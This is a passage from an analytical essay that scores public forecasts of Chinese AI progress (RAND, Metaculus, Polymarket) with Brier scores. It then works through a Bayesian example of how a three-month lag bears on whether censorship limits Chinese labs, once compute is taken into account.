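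### Forecasts and how they turned out

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about Chinese AI progress since at least 2023. In October 2024 the think tank RAND asked participants on its public forecasting platform whether a Chinese model would rank in the top three on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) within 12 months. The 88 participants gave this a 30 per cent chance, and DeepSeek-R1 reached the top three in under four months, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024).

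Forecasters on Metaculus had been more optimistic. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened in January 2024, reached a forecast of 81 per cent, and resolved as Yes five weeks after opening. The question must have defined "frontier" more loosely than Epoch AI does. In March 2025 Metaculus asked whether a Chinese model would finish the quarter with a higher Arena score than every Anthropic model (Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic* (2025)), and asked the same about OpenAI and Google.

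| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three on Arena within a year (RAND, 2024) | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| A frontier Chinese model before 2027 (Metaculus, 2024) | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Above all Anthropic models (Metaculus, 2025) | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Above all OpenAI models (Metaculus, 2025) | 26% | No | 0.07 |
| Above all Google models (Metaculus, 2025) | 25% | No | 0.06 |

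The average score is 0.16, better than always answering 50 per cent. The only large error was underestimating a Chinese lab. The three questions from 2025 are weak evidence of foresight, because they opened and closed on one day, less than three weeks before the quarter ended. The outcomes are evidence against the view that Chinese models cannot compete, but they don't settle whether one can lead.

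Extrapolating a trend did worse. Dborin fitted a line to the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted, about six months ahead, that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted the result because the average across his 18 benchmarks was flat. On that day, Raschka's separate index showed the best open model 93 days behind.

Most forecasts that were still open when last priced favour a continued American lead. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) gives median forecasts for that lead on 1 January 2027 of 2.4 months on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills; 2.9 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; and 3.1 on a broader measure. Traders on Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* put the chance at 8 per cent, though they had committed only a few thousand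 dollars. An earlier market on a Chinese model becoming number one by 30 June stood at about 2 per cent, according to Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* (2026).

None of these questions mentions censorship or holds compute fixed, so their answers can't settle the ceiling claim. A better question would be how far behind a Chinese model will be if its developer used at least half the compute of the largest American run.

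### How much a three-month gap should change a forecast

A Bayesian update shows why compute matters so much in reading the gap. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that censorship adds d = 3 months to the lag of the leading Chinese labs, and a 70 per cent chance that it adds nothing. Let m be the lag the forecaster expects from everything else, chiefly compute, and σ the uncertainty of that estimate in months. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, observing a gap of x months multiplies the odds that censorship matters by

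exp(d × (x − m − d/2) / σ²)

This is greater than 1 only if x exceeds m + d/2. With d = 3, a three-month gap is evidence for an effect of censorship only if the forecaster expected a lag of less than 1.5 months without censorship.

The 30 per cent, the three months and the first three rows below are illustrative. The last row is based on the Metaculus question on training runs of 10²⁶ operations, where 14 forecasters expected China to be 11.6 months behind, with a middle range of 6.6 to 16.1 months, or a σ of about 7.

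| Lag expected without censorship (m) | Uncertainty (σ) | Odds multiplied by | Chance that censorship adds three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2 months | 3.08 | 57% |
| 1.5 months | 2 months | 1.00 | 30% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 0.43 | 16% |
| 11.6 months | 7 months | 0.54 | 19% |

A forecaster who ignores compute would raise the chance that the ceiling claim is true from 30 to 57 per cent. One who expects the chip shortage to set Chinese labs back by six months or more should lower it, because the labs are less far behind than the shortage alone would predict. Even the eight-month gap that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro would raise the chance only to 32 per cent if the expected setback is 6 months, and would lower it to 24 per cent if the expected setback is 11.6 months.

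The answer therefore depends mostly on m, which nobody knows well. Someone who thinks distillation and clever engineering have already offset most of the chip handicap should choose an m near zero, and the gap would again point towards censorship. Comparing models trained with equal compute would remove much of this doubt. If three consecutive releases were each three months behind despite equal compute, and were independent, they would multiply the odds by about 29 and raise the chance from 30 to 93 per cent. Successive models from one lab share data, staff and methods, so the real increase would be smaller.
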